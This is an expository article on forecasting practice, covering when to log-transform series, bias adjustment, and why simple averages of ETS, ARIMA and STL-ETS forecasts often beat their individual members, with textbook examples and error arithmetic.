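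Lütkepohl and Xu explain this by the variance. In Norway, taking logs evened out the quarterly changes. In the UK, the changes grew over time in pounds but shrank in logs, so logs overcorrected. The trend probably accounts for part of these effects too. If a series grows 5% a year for twenty years, from 100 to 265, a levels model that projects the average past change forecasts a rise of about 8 next year, but the series will rise by 13 if it keeps growing at 5%. If growth has slowed, as it did in Japan after the 1980s, a log model forecasts too large a rise, because it applies the old percentage to a much larger base.

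All the GDP and consumption series were seasonally adjusted, and stock indices have little seasonality. These large gains and losses therefore come from the effect of logs on trend and variance. They don't measure the benefit of stabilising a growing seasonal pattern, which was the original reason for taking logs.

### Telling in advance which series need logs

Since logs can help greatly or do serious damage, the forecaster needs a way to tell when to use them. Proietti and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?*, examined 530 seasonally unadjusted monthly series covering industrial production and retail turnover in Europe and the US. They estimated the Box-Cox parameter $\lambda$ from the size of the one-step forecast errors, without assuming normality. The estimate was compatible with no transformation for 431 series and with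 logs for 94 of the other 99, so in practice the choice was between these two options.

They then ran a rolling-origin test, fitting autoregressions to each series' year-on-year changes over a moving window of six or ten years, with several values of $\lambda$, and forecasting up to 24 months ahead. The best transformed forecast was significantly better than the untransformed one for 18% of the series at one month ahead, but for only 7% at twelve months.

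Even these shares may overstate the benefit of transforming. Proietti and Lütkepohl compared the untransformed forecast with the best of seven alternatives, and picking the best after seeing the results should produce more false positives than the nominal 5%. The 7% at twelve months is therefore consistent with no benefit. They also tested only whether a transformation improved the forecast, so they did not count the series for which one was significantly worse.

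Their estimate of $\lambda$ helped somewhat in choosing which series to transform. Transformation significantly improved the one-month forecasts for 29 (29%) of the 99 series where the estimate indicated it, and for 69 (16%) of the 431 where it did not. A forecaster who followed the estimate would therefore have transformed 70 series for no significant gain and missed a significant gain in 69 others.

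Castle and colleagues have a simpler rule, which they added to the Theta method, so their results bear on neither ETS nor ARIMA directly. They estimated $\lambda$ for the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series, restricted to the range from 0 to 1, and found the values piled up at the two ends. That led them to drop the estimation and compare variances instead. Their rule takes logs if every observation is above 1 and

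$$e^{2\,\overline{\log y}}\;\mathrm{var}(\Delta \log y) \;<\; 1.3^2\;\mathrm{var}(\Delta y),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from one period to the next and $\overline{\log y}$ is the mean of the logged series. The exponential term converts the left side to the original units, using the typical level of the series. With a factor of 1 the rule would choose whichever scale had the steadier changes. The factor 1.3 tilts it towards logs, and the authors set it by looking at forecast performance. The outcome is close to taking logs always. About 3% of the yearly M4 series stayed in levels, 2% of the quarterly and monthly ones, and under 1% of the rest.

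On the M3 competition data, sMAPE fell from 16.72 to 16.00 for yearly series, from 9.24 to 9.15 for quarterly series and from 13.91 to 13.57 for monthly series. MASE also fell, by 1% to 3%. The quarterly gain disappeared when Castle and colleagues dropped the last observation of every series and repeated the test, with the two versions tied at 9.26. The yearly gain grew to more than one point (17.07 to 15.91) and the monthly gain held.

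The gains must come from the trend and the level rather than from growing seasonal swings, because both versions divide out the seasonal pattern before forecasting and the largest improvement came in the yearly data, which have no season. The ordinary Theta method adds half of the average past change in units, while the logged version adds half of the average past growth rate, which suits economic series that grow by percentages. This gives some reason to expect a gain for ARIMA with drift as well, though Castle and colleagues didn't test it. They tuned the factor of 1.3 on forecast performance, so the improvement might be somewhat smaller on new series.

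### Whether to adjust for bias

In theory, the bias-adjusted forecast should always have a lower squared error than the plain back-transformed forecast. The three studies of ARIMA-type models compared the two on this measure, and the advantage was unreliable.

Nelson and Granger compared five methods on 21 series. Adjusted logs had the lowest RMSE for 9 of the series one period ahead and for 13 ten periods ahead, far more than any other method. But on average over all the series, plain logs had the lower RMSE, and at ten periods the adjusted version was 6% worse. The adjusted forecasts were evidently often slightly better and occasionally much worse. A likely cause is that the adjustment grows with $s^2$, so it can push a long-range forecast much too high when the estimate of $s$ is too high or the errors are far from normal.

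In Lütkepohl and Xu's simulations, the adjusted forecasts were, if anything, very slightly worse than the plain log forecasts, because the forecaster has to estimate the variance from a short sample. On their stock indices, the adjusted forecasts were about equal or slightly better. Proietti and Lütkepohl found that one month ahead, the plain forecasts were significantly better for 34 series and the adjusted ones for 10. At twelve months, the plain forecasts were significantly better for 5 series and the adjusted ones for 17. This makes sense because one month ahead the adjustment is a fraction of a percent, so any error in estimating it can outweigh the benefit.

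The adjustment is therefore a minor decision at short horizons for an average of ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS. Castle and colleagues left it out of their own M4 entry, which suited a competition scored on absolute errors. The adjustment matters more for forecasts a year or more ahead that will be summed or judged by squared error. For those, the forecaster should check the size of the factor and then adjust every logged member. If the factor is 1.3 or more, $s$ is above 0.7, and the forecaster should question whether the log model is plausible for that series.

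## A worked series: spending on eating out in Australia

Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos demonstrate forecast averaging on Australian retail data in their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*. The second and third editions both caption the data as monthly expenditure on eating out, but they use different series, model pools and software.

### Five methods in the second edition

The second edition's series has 426 monthly values, from April 1982 to September 2017, in billions of dollars. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos hold back the last 60 months and fit five methods to the rest. ETS gets the original data, and ARIMA and STL-ETS get logs because additive methods handle growing seasonal swings poorly. The fourth method is a small neural network that takes past values of the series as inputs. The fifth, TBATS, is a form of exponential smoothing that represents the seasonal pattern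 with sine and cosine waves. Each method forecasts all 60 months using only data up to September 2012, and the combination is the simple average of the five forecasts.

An older build of the section *Forecast combinations* and the publisher's current edition are both online, and they have different RMSEs for this example.

| Method | Older build | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.1370 | 0.1370 |
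| ARIMA, on logs | 0.1215 | 0.1592 |
| STL-ETS, on logs | 0.2145 | 0.1931 |
| Neural network | 0.3177 | 0.3177 |
| TBATS | 0.0884 | 0.0941 |
| Simple average | 0.0719 | 0.0716 |

Spending averaged roughly $3.4 billion a month in the test period, so the simple average's RMSE is about 2% of a typical month's spending and the neural network's is about 9%.

The older build's commentary praises TBATS and describes the average as "not far behind", although the average's RMSE is 19% lower than that of TBATS. The current edition corrects the wording to "even better".

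Software versions explain only part of this. The ETS and neural network figures agree in both columns, so the data and the split must be the same. The ARIMA and STL-ETS code is also identical, but ARIMA's RMSE rose by 31% and that of STL-ETS fell by 10%, so the software must have changed. For TBATS, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos also turned on bias adjustment, and either change could have moved its figure. But the average ranks first in both columns, so the difference between these two versions can't account for the old sentence. Perhaps that sentence describes a still earlier run in which TBATS won, and a later build updated the numbers but not the text. Neither version of the section lists its package versions, so this is a guess. CRAN's *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models* (2026) documents version 9.0.1 of the package, and anyone who runs the code today may get a third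 set of figures.

The software change also reversed the order of ARIMA and ETS, with ARIMA ahead in the older figures and ETS ahead in the current ones. The average's result changed by only 0.4%, partly by luck, because its members' results moved in both directions.

The average's RMSE of 0.072 was far below 0.180, the mean of the five methods' RMSEs in the current edition. The average would have scored 0.180 if all five methods had made proportional errors in the same direction every month, and about 0.087 if their errors had been unrelated. Its actual score was lower than both, so on balance the errors must have offset one another. RMSE discards the sign of each error, so we can't tell from these figures which methods forecast too high and which too low.

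### Three methods in the third edition

Section 13.4 of the third edition uses only ETS, STL-ETS and ARIMA, on a series of take-away food revenue from April 1982 to December 2018. The code below uses the fable package.

1. Pick out the take-away category in a table of Australian retail turnover and add up the states to get one national series.
2. Keep the 381 months up to December 2013 for training and the 60 months from 2014 to 2018 for testing.
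3. Fit ETS to the original data, and ARIMA and STL-ETS to the logs, with the STL seasonal pattern held fixed.
4. Define the combination as the sum of the three fitted models divided by three.
5. Forecast five years ahead from all four and compute their errors.

In step 4 the forecaster does arithmetic on models instead of on forecasts, but the result is the same. tidyverts, the project that develops fable, has an automated test which checks that adding two models and halving the sum gives the mean of their forecasts. For January 2014, the first test month, ETS forecast 1,289, STL-ETS 1,326 and ARIMA 1,283, and the combination was 1,299. (The book's plot has "$ billion" on its axis, but the units are millions.)

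A student group re-ran the chapter with fable 0.3.2 and got the following results. The mean error is the actual value minus the forecast, averaged over the 60 months, so a positive number means the forecasts were too low on average.

| Method | Mean error | RMSE | MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 8.1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 0.78 |
| ARIMA, on logs | −25.4 | 46.2 | 38.9 | 0.95 |
| STL-ETS, on logs | −36.9 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 1.26 |
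| ETS | 86.5 | 122 | 101 | 2.46 |

The average beat ARIMA, the best single method, by 11% on RMSE and 18% on MAE, even though one of the three forecasts in it came from ETS, whose RMSE was more than two and a half times ARIMA's.

The models' mean errors largely cancel in the average. ETS forecasts were too low by a mean of $86.5 million a month, while ARIMA and STL-ETS forecasts were too high. Each error counts for a third, so ETS contributes +28.8, ARIMA −8.5 and STL-ETS −12.3, leaving +8.1 (the terms are rounded). The errors probably have opposite signs because the pool mixes linear and compound trends, and take-away spending seems to have grown at a pace between the two.

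Including ETS almost certainly improved the average, even though ETS was the least accurate of the three methods. An average of ARIMA and STL-ETS alone would have had a mean error of −31, so its forecasts would have been too high by an average of $31 million a month, whereas the three-method average was too low by $8 million. The table doesn't give the pair's RMSE, but it could match the three-method average's 41.0 only if the two methods' errors, measured around their means, had a correlation of about −0.3. That is unlikely, because both methods model the logged series and face the same surprises in the same months.

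Including ETS improved the average only because its forecasts were too low. If ETS had missed by the same $86.5 million on the high side, the average would have had a mean error of about −$50 million and an RMSE of at least $50 million, which is worse than ARIMA alone. Whether a model helps the average therefore depends on the direction of its errors as well as their size.

### When the members err in the same direction

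Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico contain nearly the same exercise for cafés, restaurants and catering, a related category. They combine only ETS and ARIMA, both fitted without logs. Training ends in September 2013, and the test again covers five years. The RMSE was $122 million for ARIMA, $133 million for ETS and $125 million for their average.

Averaging the ARIMA and ETS forecasts did not cancel their errors, because both methods forecast too low in practically every one of the 60 months. ARIMA was too low by $112 million on average and ETS by $128 million, and each method's MAE equals its mean error to the nearest million. The averaged forecast had a mean error of $120 million, halfway between the two.

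Averaging was still a reasonable decision. Its error was 3 higher than ARIMA's and 8 lower than ETS's, and in September 2013 nobody could have known which of the two would be better. But a textbook that used this category and this pool would have reported that the best single method beat the average. Cafés and take-away shops are closely related categories in the same retail statistics, yet switching from one to the other and changing the pool was enough to change the result.

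### One test period is one draw

The take-away example has 60 test months, but all 60 forecasts start from the same date. If a method's trend is too flat in December 2013, it is too flat for the next five years, and the errors come in long runs with the same sign. In the student group's output, the correlation between one month's error and the next is 0.75 for the average and 0.88 for ETS. By a standard approximation, the average's 60 errors carry about as much information about their mean as nine independent errors would, and the ETS errors about as much as four.

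The single RMSE also covers every horizon from one month to 60, so it mixes easy forecasts with hard ones. For the second edition's series, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos used an ARIMA model estimated on the training data to make one-month-ahead forecasts through the test period, with each new observation added as it arrived. The RMSE was 0.046, against 0.159 for the automatic ARIMA forecasts made all at once. The two ARIMA models aren't identical, but most of that gap must come from the horizon. A company that reforecasts every month would care mainly about the short horizons, which the textbook's RMSEs don't separate out.

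The order of the methods also differed between test periods in the third edition's example, which once included a fourth method, a neural network fitted to logs. In *Prediction interval for a simple average forecast combination*, a thread on a forum for R users, a reader shortened the test to 2017 and 2018, and Hyndman scored each method's 95% prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes. ETS scored best, followed by the neural network, ARIMA, the average and STL-ETS. Over the book's own test period, 2014 to 2018, the three-member average had the best interval score, and STL-ETS was the best single method, ahead of ETS. STL-ETS was therefore the best single method in one test and the worst in the other, on the same series, though the comparison is loose because the scores are for intervals and both the pool and the length of the test changed.

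Hyndman also wrote in the thread that he had dropped the neural network from the book's example "to get much better results". That is reasonable in a coding lesson, but he chose the pool after seeing how the candidates did on the test data, so the gain in the published table is probably larger than a forecaster would get by fixing the three members in advance. In the second edition, however, the pool kept a neural network with by far the largest error, and the average still came first.

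Repeating the comparison with a rolling origin would deal with some of these problems. With the second edition's 426 months, a first training period of 20 years and 60-month forecasts, moving forward a month at a time gives 127 origins instead of one. The forecaster could then report the errors separately for each horizon, count how often the average beat the best member, and check whether ETS regularly forecasts too low or did so by chance from one origin. More usefully, the forecaster could test whether the average beats the method that had looked best up to that point. The textbook's tables instead compare the average with the method that turned out best, which nobody could have identified beforehand.

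The 127 five-year tests would overlap heavily, though, because consecutive tests share 59 of their 60 months. Only three five-year test periods fit into the data without overlapping. At a one-year horizon, 15 would fit, which is still a modest number.

Even a perfect rolling test would cover only one Australian series. Machine Learning Mastery's *Comparing Classical and Machine Learning Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* reports that a 2018 paper criticised claims for new machine-learning methods because they rested on a few series or only one. The same criticism applies to claims for a simple average. The eating-out examples show that averaging can beat every member, even when one member is poor, and anyone can check this by running the code. But the second edition concludes that the combination is "almost always close to, or better than, the best component method". freerangestats.info's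 *Forecast Combination* (2016) is more cautious about the average of ETS and ARIMA, which it says wins "in the long run, not every time". Both claims are about how often averaging does well, so supporting them takes results from hundreds or thousands of series.

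## What the arithmetic of forecast errors predicts

Some claims about averaging follow from arithmetic and hold for any data, so they don't need to be tested on thousands of series. Others depend on how accurate the individual forecasts are and how closely their errors are correlated. For those, the arithmetic gives the exact point at which averaging stops helping.

### The error of an average

Suppose $n$ members forecast the same period. Write $f_i$ for the forecast of member $i$, $\bar f$ for the simple average and $y$ for the actual value. Each member's error consists of the average's error and the member's distance from the average:

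$$y - f_i = (y-\bar f) - (f_i-\bar f).$$

Square both sides and take the mean over the members. The cross term contains the sum of the distances from the average, which is zero, so it drops out:

$$(y-\bar f)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (y-f_i)^2 \;-\; \frac1n\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition, and *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for any non-negative weights that add up to one and notes that it applies only to squared error.

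If three forecasts are 100, 104 and 114, their average is 106 and their spread is $(36+4+64)/3 = 34.7$. The table gives the absolute errors for two possible actual values.

| Forecast | Error if actual is 107 | Squared | Error if actual is 120 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 49 | 20 | 400 |
| 104 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 256 |
| 114 | 7 | 49 | 6 | 36 |
| Mean of the three errors | 5.7 | 35.7 | 14 | 230.7 |
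| Simple average, 106 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 196 |

In both cases, the squared error of the simple average is 34.7 lower than the mean squared error of its members. If the actual value is 107, this reduction removes nearly all of the error, and the average beats every member. If the actual value is 120, the average still beats the typical member, but the forecast of 114 is much closer.

The same identity holds over a whole test period if the mean spread replaces the spread. In the take-away example, the three methods had an average mean squared error of 7,042. Subtracting the mean spread reduced this by 76%, to 1,681 for the averaged forecast. For cafés and restaurants, where ETS and ARIMA both forecast too low, the reduction was only about 4%.

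### What the average can never do worse than

The spread can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of the members' squared errors, whatever the bias, correlation or quality of the methods.

The average forecast's MAE also can't exceed the mean of the members' MAEs, because the average's error is the mean of the members' errors, and positive and negative errors offset each other. The same limit holds for MASE, which divides MAE by a constant for each series, and for RMSE.

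The expected squared error of a member picked at random is larger than the squared error of the average forecast by exactly the spread. In the example, this difference is 34.7 whatever the actual value turns out to be. A forecaster can calculate the difference as soon as the forecasts exist, but not what share of the error averaging will remove.

The guarantee applies to the ordinary average in the original units, but not to an average taken in logs. For example, if the forecasts are 10, 110 and 130 and the actual value is 120, the individual forecasts miss by 43.3 on average and the ordinary average misses by 36.7. Averaging in logs gives the geometric mean, 52.3, which misses by 67.7.

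sMAPE escapes the guarantee too, because the forecast appears in its denominator. If the actual value is 90, the forecasts of 100, 104 and 114 have sMAPEs of 10.5%, 14.4% and 23.5%, with a mean of 16.2%. The average, 106, has an sMAPE of 16.3%. When a forecast is too high, raising it further also raises the denominator, so each extra unit of error adds less than the one before. The far-off forecast of 114 then costs less than its distance would suggest, and averaging forfeits that discount. Below the actual value the effect reverses, and averaging gains slightly more than under absolute error. The violations are small when the forecasts are close together, but a competition scored on sMAPE could in principle rank an average behind its typical member.

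### Forecasts on both sides of the actual value

The guarantee concerns the mean of the members' errors, and the best member's error is never above that mean. In a single period, the average forecast can beat every member only if the forecasts bracket the actual value, meaning that at least one is too high and at least one too low. If all are too low, the highest forecast is closest, and the average lies below it.

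The average of two forecasts can beat both only if they bracket the actual value, but bracketing does not guarantee it. Suppose one forecast is too high by $a$ and the other too low by a smaller amount $b$. Their average misses by $(a-b)/2$, which is less than $b$ only if $a < 3b$. If the actual value is 107, the forecasts of 104 and 114 miss by 3 and 7, and their average misses by 2. If the actual value is 105, they miss by 1 and 9, and their average misses by 4, so the average is less accurate than the forecast of 104.

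For two methods, bracketing also accounts for the whole difference between the average forecast's MAE and the mean of the two methods' MAEs. When both forecasts fall on the same side of the actual value, the average's absolute error equals the mean of their absolute errors. When they fall on opposite sides, it is lower than that mean by the smaller of the two absolute errors. If two methods bracket the actual value in one month in five, and the smaller error in those months averages 3 units, their average has an MAE 0.6 units below the mean of their MAEs.

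Wang, Hyndman, Li and colleagues (2022), in a review also titled *Forecast combinations*, say that forecasters would like the forecasts they combine to fall on opposite sides of the outcome, but that this rarely happens because the methods usually share data and resemble each other.

A forecaster could get more bracketing by adding unusual forecasts to the pool, but this can make the average less accurate. Adding a forecast of 140 to the pair of 104 and 114, with an actual value of 107, raises the spread from 25 to 230 and the members' mean squared error from 29 to 382. The average's squared error, which is the difference between the two, rises from 4 to 152. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) therefore scores a pool on both its members' accuracy and its diversity, with an adjustable weight on diversity. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations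 perform better than others?*, took the nine methods in the M4 competition's best combination and dropped those that were inaccurate or had highly correlated errors. A trimmed mean of the rest, which leaves out the extreme forecasts, did almost as well as the original combination.

### When the average beats the better of two methods

Over many periods, an average can beat the better method without bracketing in most of them. Take two unbiased methods whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1 \le \sigma_2$ and correlation $r$. The error of their average has variance

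$$\tfrac14\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2r\sigma_1\sigma_2\right).$$

The average beats the better method when this is below $\sigma_1^2$. Dividing by $\sigma_1^2$ and writing $k=\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ gives $k^2+2rk-3<0$, so the condition is

$$k < -r+\sqrt{r^2+3}.$$

The average is therefore more accurate than the better method only if the worse method isn't too much worse, and the limit on how much worse it can be falls as the correlation rises. At $r=1$ the limit is 1, so averaging can't help. At $r=-1$ it is 3, the same factor as in the single-period case.

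If three forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have the same correlation $r$, the error variance of their average is $(1+2r)/3$ times that of one forecast. The RMSE is multiplied by the square root of that factor. The table gives both results, along with the share of periods in which two methods' forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the actual value if their errors were jointly normal with mean zero.

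| Error correlation $r$ | Two methods: largest ratio $k$ at which averaging wins | Two methods: share of periods bracketed | Three equal methods: variance factor | Three equal methods: fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 50% | 0.33 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 33% | 0.67 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 20% | 0.87 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 14% | 0.93 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 10% | 0.97 | 2% |

When two methods' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.9, their equal-weight average does not beat the better method if the other's typical error is just 6% larger. At the same correlation, averaging three equally accurate methods reduces the typical error by only about 3%.

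The condition also works for biased methods if the forecaster uses RMSE instead of the standard deviation and computes the correlation without subtracting each method's mean error. In the café example, the RMSEs of ARIMA, ETS and their average imply a correlation of about 0.92. At that correlation, the average beats ARIMA only if ETS's RMSE is less than 1.04 times ARIMA's. It was 1.09 times ARIMA's, so the average had a higher RMSE than ARIMA.

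A high correlation between two methods' errors can mislead, though, because it often comes from shocks that no method could foresee. Shared shocks limit how much the average can gain but don't affect which forecast is most accurate. Suppose two methods both miss a shock with a standard deviation of 3 and add independent mistakes of their own, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Their total errors have standard deviations of 3.16 and 3.35 and a correlation of 0.85. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.06, below the limit of 1.08, so the average beats both methods even though one method's own mistakes are 50% larger than the other's. The shock adds the same amount to all three error variances, so it doesn't change their order. But the gain is only 1%, because the average's error has a standard deviation of 3.13, against 3.16 for the better method.

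Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, found a similar condition for two models that each leave out a variable the other includes. When the two variables are unrelated, averaging beats the better model if the worse one's extra squared error is less than three times the better one's, which corresponds to the ratio of 1.73 in the first row of the table. They describe averaging as insurance against the worst forecast, with a possible bonus of beating the best.

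### Larger pools

For any number of unbiased members, Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, writes the error variance of the average as

$$\frac1n \times \text{mean variance} \;+\; \frac{n-1}{n}\times\text{mean covariance}.$$

With three members the covariances have two-thirds of the weight, and with ten members 90%. Adding members reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the errors they share. If every pair of members has an error correlation of 0.9, averaging an unlimited number of equally good members would lower the RMSE by 5%, and averaging three already lowers it by 3%. Käso uses this to argue against Chan and Pauwels's earlier explanation, which attributed the success of averages to large pools with uncorrelated errors. In practice, errors are rarely uncorrelated and pools are often small.

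A third member also has to be nearly as good as the first two. If the first two are equally accurate and all pairs have a correlation of 0.9, adding a third improves the average only if its error is less than 2.7% larger than theirs. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 18%. Whether adding STL-ETS to ETS and ARIMA helps therefore depends on both its own accuracy and how its errors relate to theirs.

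Käso gives two limits on the mean correlation between the members' errors, both based on the number of members, $n$, and the ratio $v$ of the smallest error variance to the largest. If the mean correlation is below the strict limit, $(nv-1)/(n-1)$, and no correlation is negative, the average must beat the best member. The looser limit replaces the largest variance with the midpoint of the smallest and largest, and below it the average should usually beat the best member. For three members, with the worst having an RMSE 10% above the best, the limits are 0.74 and 0.86.

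Käso checked both limits on the 100,000 series of M4, combining the best five, ten and fifteen of 25 available forecasts for each series. Below the strict limit, the average beat the best member almost every time. Between the limits, it did so 71.5% of the time. Above the looser limit, the average of five beat the best member for only about 2% of the monthly and quarterly series and 4% of the yearly ones. These results confirm the arithmetic but have little practical use, because Käso calculated the correlations from the same test errors used to determine the winner. The comparison also used error variances, which leave out bias. Käso doesn't report how many series fell into each group, so we can't tell from this test how often the condition holds.

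### How closely ETS and ARIMA errors are related

There are good reasons to expect a high correlation between the errors of ETS and ARIMA. Both methods use only the past of one series, and the same future surprises hit both. They can also end up with the same model. In simple exponential smoothing, $y_t = \ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ and the level changes by $\alpha\varepsilon_t$ each period. Subtracting the equation for one period from that for the next gives

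$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t - (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

which is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1 = -(1-\alpha)$. If the software selects ETS(A,N,N) and ARIMA(0,1,1) for the same series, the two forecasts will be almost identical. An average of three members then gives two-thirds of the weight to what is really one forecast.

The methods' forecasts differ when the software picks a form that has no equivalent in the other family, or when the forecaster takes logs for one method and not the other. The horizon probably matters too. Suppose the series takes random monthly steps with a standard deviation of 5, and each method adds an independent error in its slope with a standard deviation of 1 per month. One month ahead, the methods share an error variance of 25 and each adds 1 of its own, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Twelve months ahead, the shared variance is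 $12\times25=300$ and each method's own is $12^2=144$, so the correlation falls to 0.68. Averaging three such methods would reduce the root mean squared error by about 1% at one month and 12% at twelve. These gains are optimistic, because methods that learn their slopes from the same history will share part of the slope error.

Published measurements of error correlation mostly concern forecasts other than automatic ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, used forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1980. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common, only one pair had a negative error correlation. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. The two forecasters in a pair usually had similar error variances, which Elliott attributes partly to poor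 forecasters dropping out. Under these conditions, averages tend to match or narrowly beat their best member. However, these forecasters were people with access to much more information than the history of GDP.

Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, measured correlations between the ten leading methods in M4. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for quarterly series, from 0.87 to 1.00 for yearly series, and from 0.19 to 0.94 for monthly series. Some overlap was inevitable because most of the ten methods were themselves combinations, often including ETS, ARIMA or Theta forecasts.

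These figures aren't quite the $r$ in the formulas either, because the formulas need errors from many forecast origins at the same horizon. Agathangelou and colleagues correlated the methods' percentage errors across the steps of one forecast, then averaged the result over the series. A yearly forecast has only six steps. This correlation also ignores a constant difference, so two methods whose errors rise and fall together would have a correlation of 1 even if one were always too high and the other always too low. The café example's 0.92 comes from ETS and ARIMA themselves, but from one series and one origin.

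### Bias that all members share

Averaging can't remove an error that every method shares. Suppose each method forecasts 10 too low on average and also has random errors with a standard deviation of 10, uncorrelated between methods. Each method alone has an RMSE of 14.1. Averaging three reduces the RMSE to 11.5, and adding more methods can't bring it below 10.

Biases in opposite directions cancel. Hendry and Clements accept this but doubt it explains much, because they see no reason for anyone to build a systematically biased model. Automatic methods, however, can produce bias without anyone intending it. In the take-away example, the bias probably came from mixing straight-line and compound trends.

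Hendry and Clements raise a stronger objection, that studies usually compare a combination with uncorrected members. A forecaster who knows that a method has been forecasting too low can add the method's past mean error to its next forecast, so some of the gain credited to combining may be available from a single corrected method. However, this correction relies on the bias persisting, and an average benefits from opposite biases without anyone having to estimate them.

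### Structural breaks

A structural break is an abrupt and lasting change in a series, such as a fall in a shop's sales when a competitor opens nearby. If the break comes after the forecast date, every method errs in the same direction, and Hendry and Clements expect little gain from averaging.

If a break in the series comes shortly before the forecast date, the methods can adjust to it differently. Suppose sales fall from 100 to 80 and stay there. A few months later, a slowly adapting method might still forecast 92, while a method that treats the drop as the start of a decline might forecast 72. They miss by 12 and 8, and their average of 82 misses by 2. If the second method were also slow and forecast 88, the average would be 90, which is less accurate than the second method alone. A break favours averaging only when the methods differ enough in how they adapt, which is more plausible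 for a pool of ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS than for several versions of one method.

Breaks also make it risky to drop a forecast from the average for poor past performance. Hendry and Clements show that a forecast that added nothing useful before a break can become the best one after it. They also reanalysed the data from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, which started modern research on combining forecasts. Simple corrections for recent errors worked well on those data, and Hendry and Clements took this as a sign that breaks explained the original gains from combining.

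In a stable world, a correct model would give the expected value given the past, which is the best forecast under squared error. Averaging it with a different forecast would make it worse. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) recounts that several discussants of a 1974 paper by Newbold and Granger argued that a gain from combining ARIMA with another method only showed that the ARIMA model was wrong. They were right, but a company with a thousand short series can't act on this, because its ARIMA models will all be wrong to some degree and nobody will have time to find better ones.

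### Why the condition is hard to check on one series

In theory, whether the simple average of two methods beats a single method depends on the correlation between their errors and the ratio of their error variances. Timmermann's 2006 handbook chapter, also titled *Forecast combinations*, likewise lists these as the main influences on the gain from combining. A forecaster can estimate them for a given series only from past errors, and the estimates are imprecise.

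Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so the limit on the ratio is 1.05, and the forecaster has 36 independent past errors from each method. The estimated ratio then has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14%. Reducing the margin to 5% takes about 300 independent errors from each method, or 25 years of monthly one-step forecasts. Few businesses have that much history, and the methods' relative accuracy could easily change over 25 years. Weights estimated from past errors are imprecise for the same reason.

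Beating the better of two methods is a stricter test than most forecasters need the average to pass, because they don't know in advance which method is better. Suppose one method's RMSE is 10% larger than the other's and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average's RMSE is then about 2% higher than the better method's. But a forecaster who selects one method on past performance will sometimes pick the wrong one, and has to pick the right one more than 77% of the time to achieve a lower mean squared error than the average. How often selection succeeds varies from series to series and can't be calculated from the error sizes and correlation alone.

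## Equal weights against weights estimated from past errors

A forecaster can also combine methods unequally, for example by giving 70% of the weight to the method that has been more accurate. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to find the split with the smallest error variance. Take two unbiased methods whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$. With a weight of $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second, the combined error has variance

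$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

which is smallest at

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose the forecast errors of two methods have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weight on the better method is $0.22/0.23$, or 0.96. The combination then has an error variance of 0.9996, compared with 1 for the better method alone and 1.0475 for the simple average. Its RMSE is therefore about 2% below that of the simple average, but almost the same as that of the better method.

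The best weight can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) points out that, for two methods, this happens when the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.91 here. At a correlation of 0.95, the better method would get a weight of 1.38 and the worse one −0.38. The worse method exaggerates errors that both share, so giving its forecast a negative weight cancels part of them.

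For any number of methods, the formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of the methods' error variances and of the covariances between each pair:

$$w^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. In words, invert the table, add up each row of the result, and divide by the total. The review *Forecast combinations* credits this extension to Newbold and Granger (1974). It also notes that a regression of the actual values on the forecasts, with coefficients that must add up to one, produces the same weights. Since equal weights are one of the options the formula considers, the best weights can't have a larger error variance than the simple average. This guarantee holds only if the forecaster knows $\Sigma$.

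### How noisy an estimated weight is

In practice, the forecaster estimates the variances and the correlation from errors in a past test window. The table shows the results for the example when the past errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Past errors | Range containing 95% of estimated weights on the better method | Average error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.35 to 2.27 | 1.100 |
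| 24 | 0.08 to 1.83 | 1.045 |
| 36 | 0.25 to 1.66 | 1.029 |
| 120 | 0.58 to 1.33 | 1.008 |

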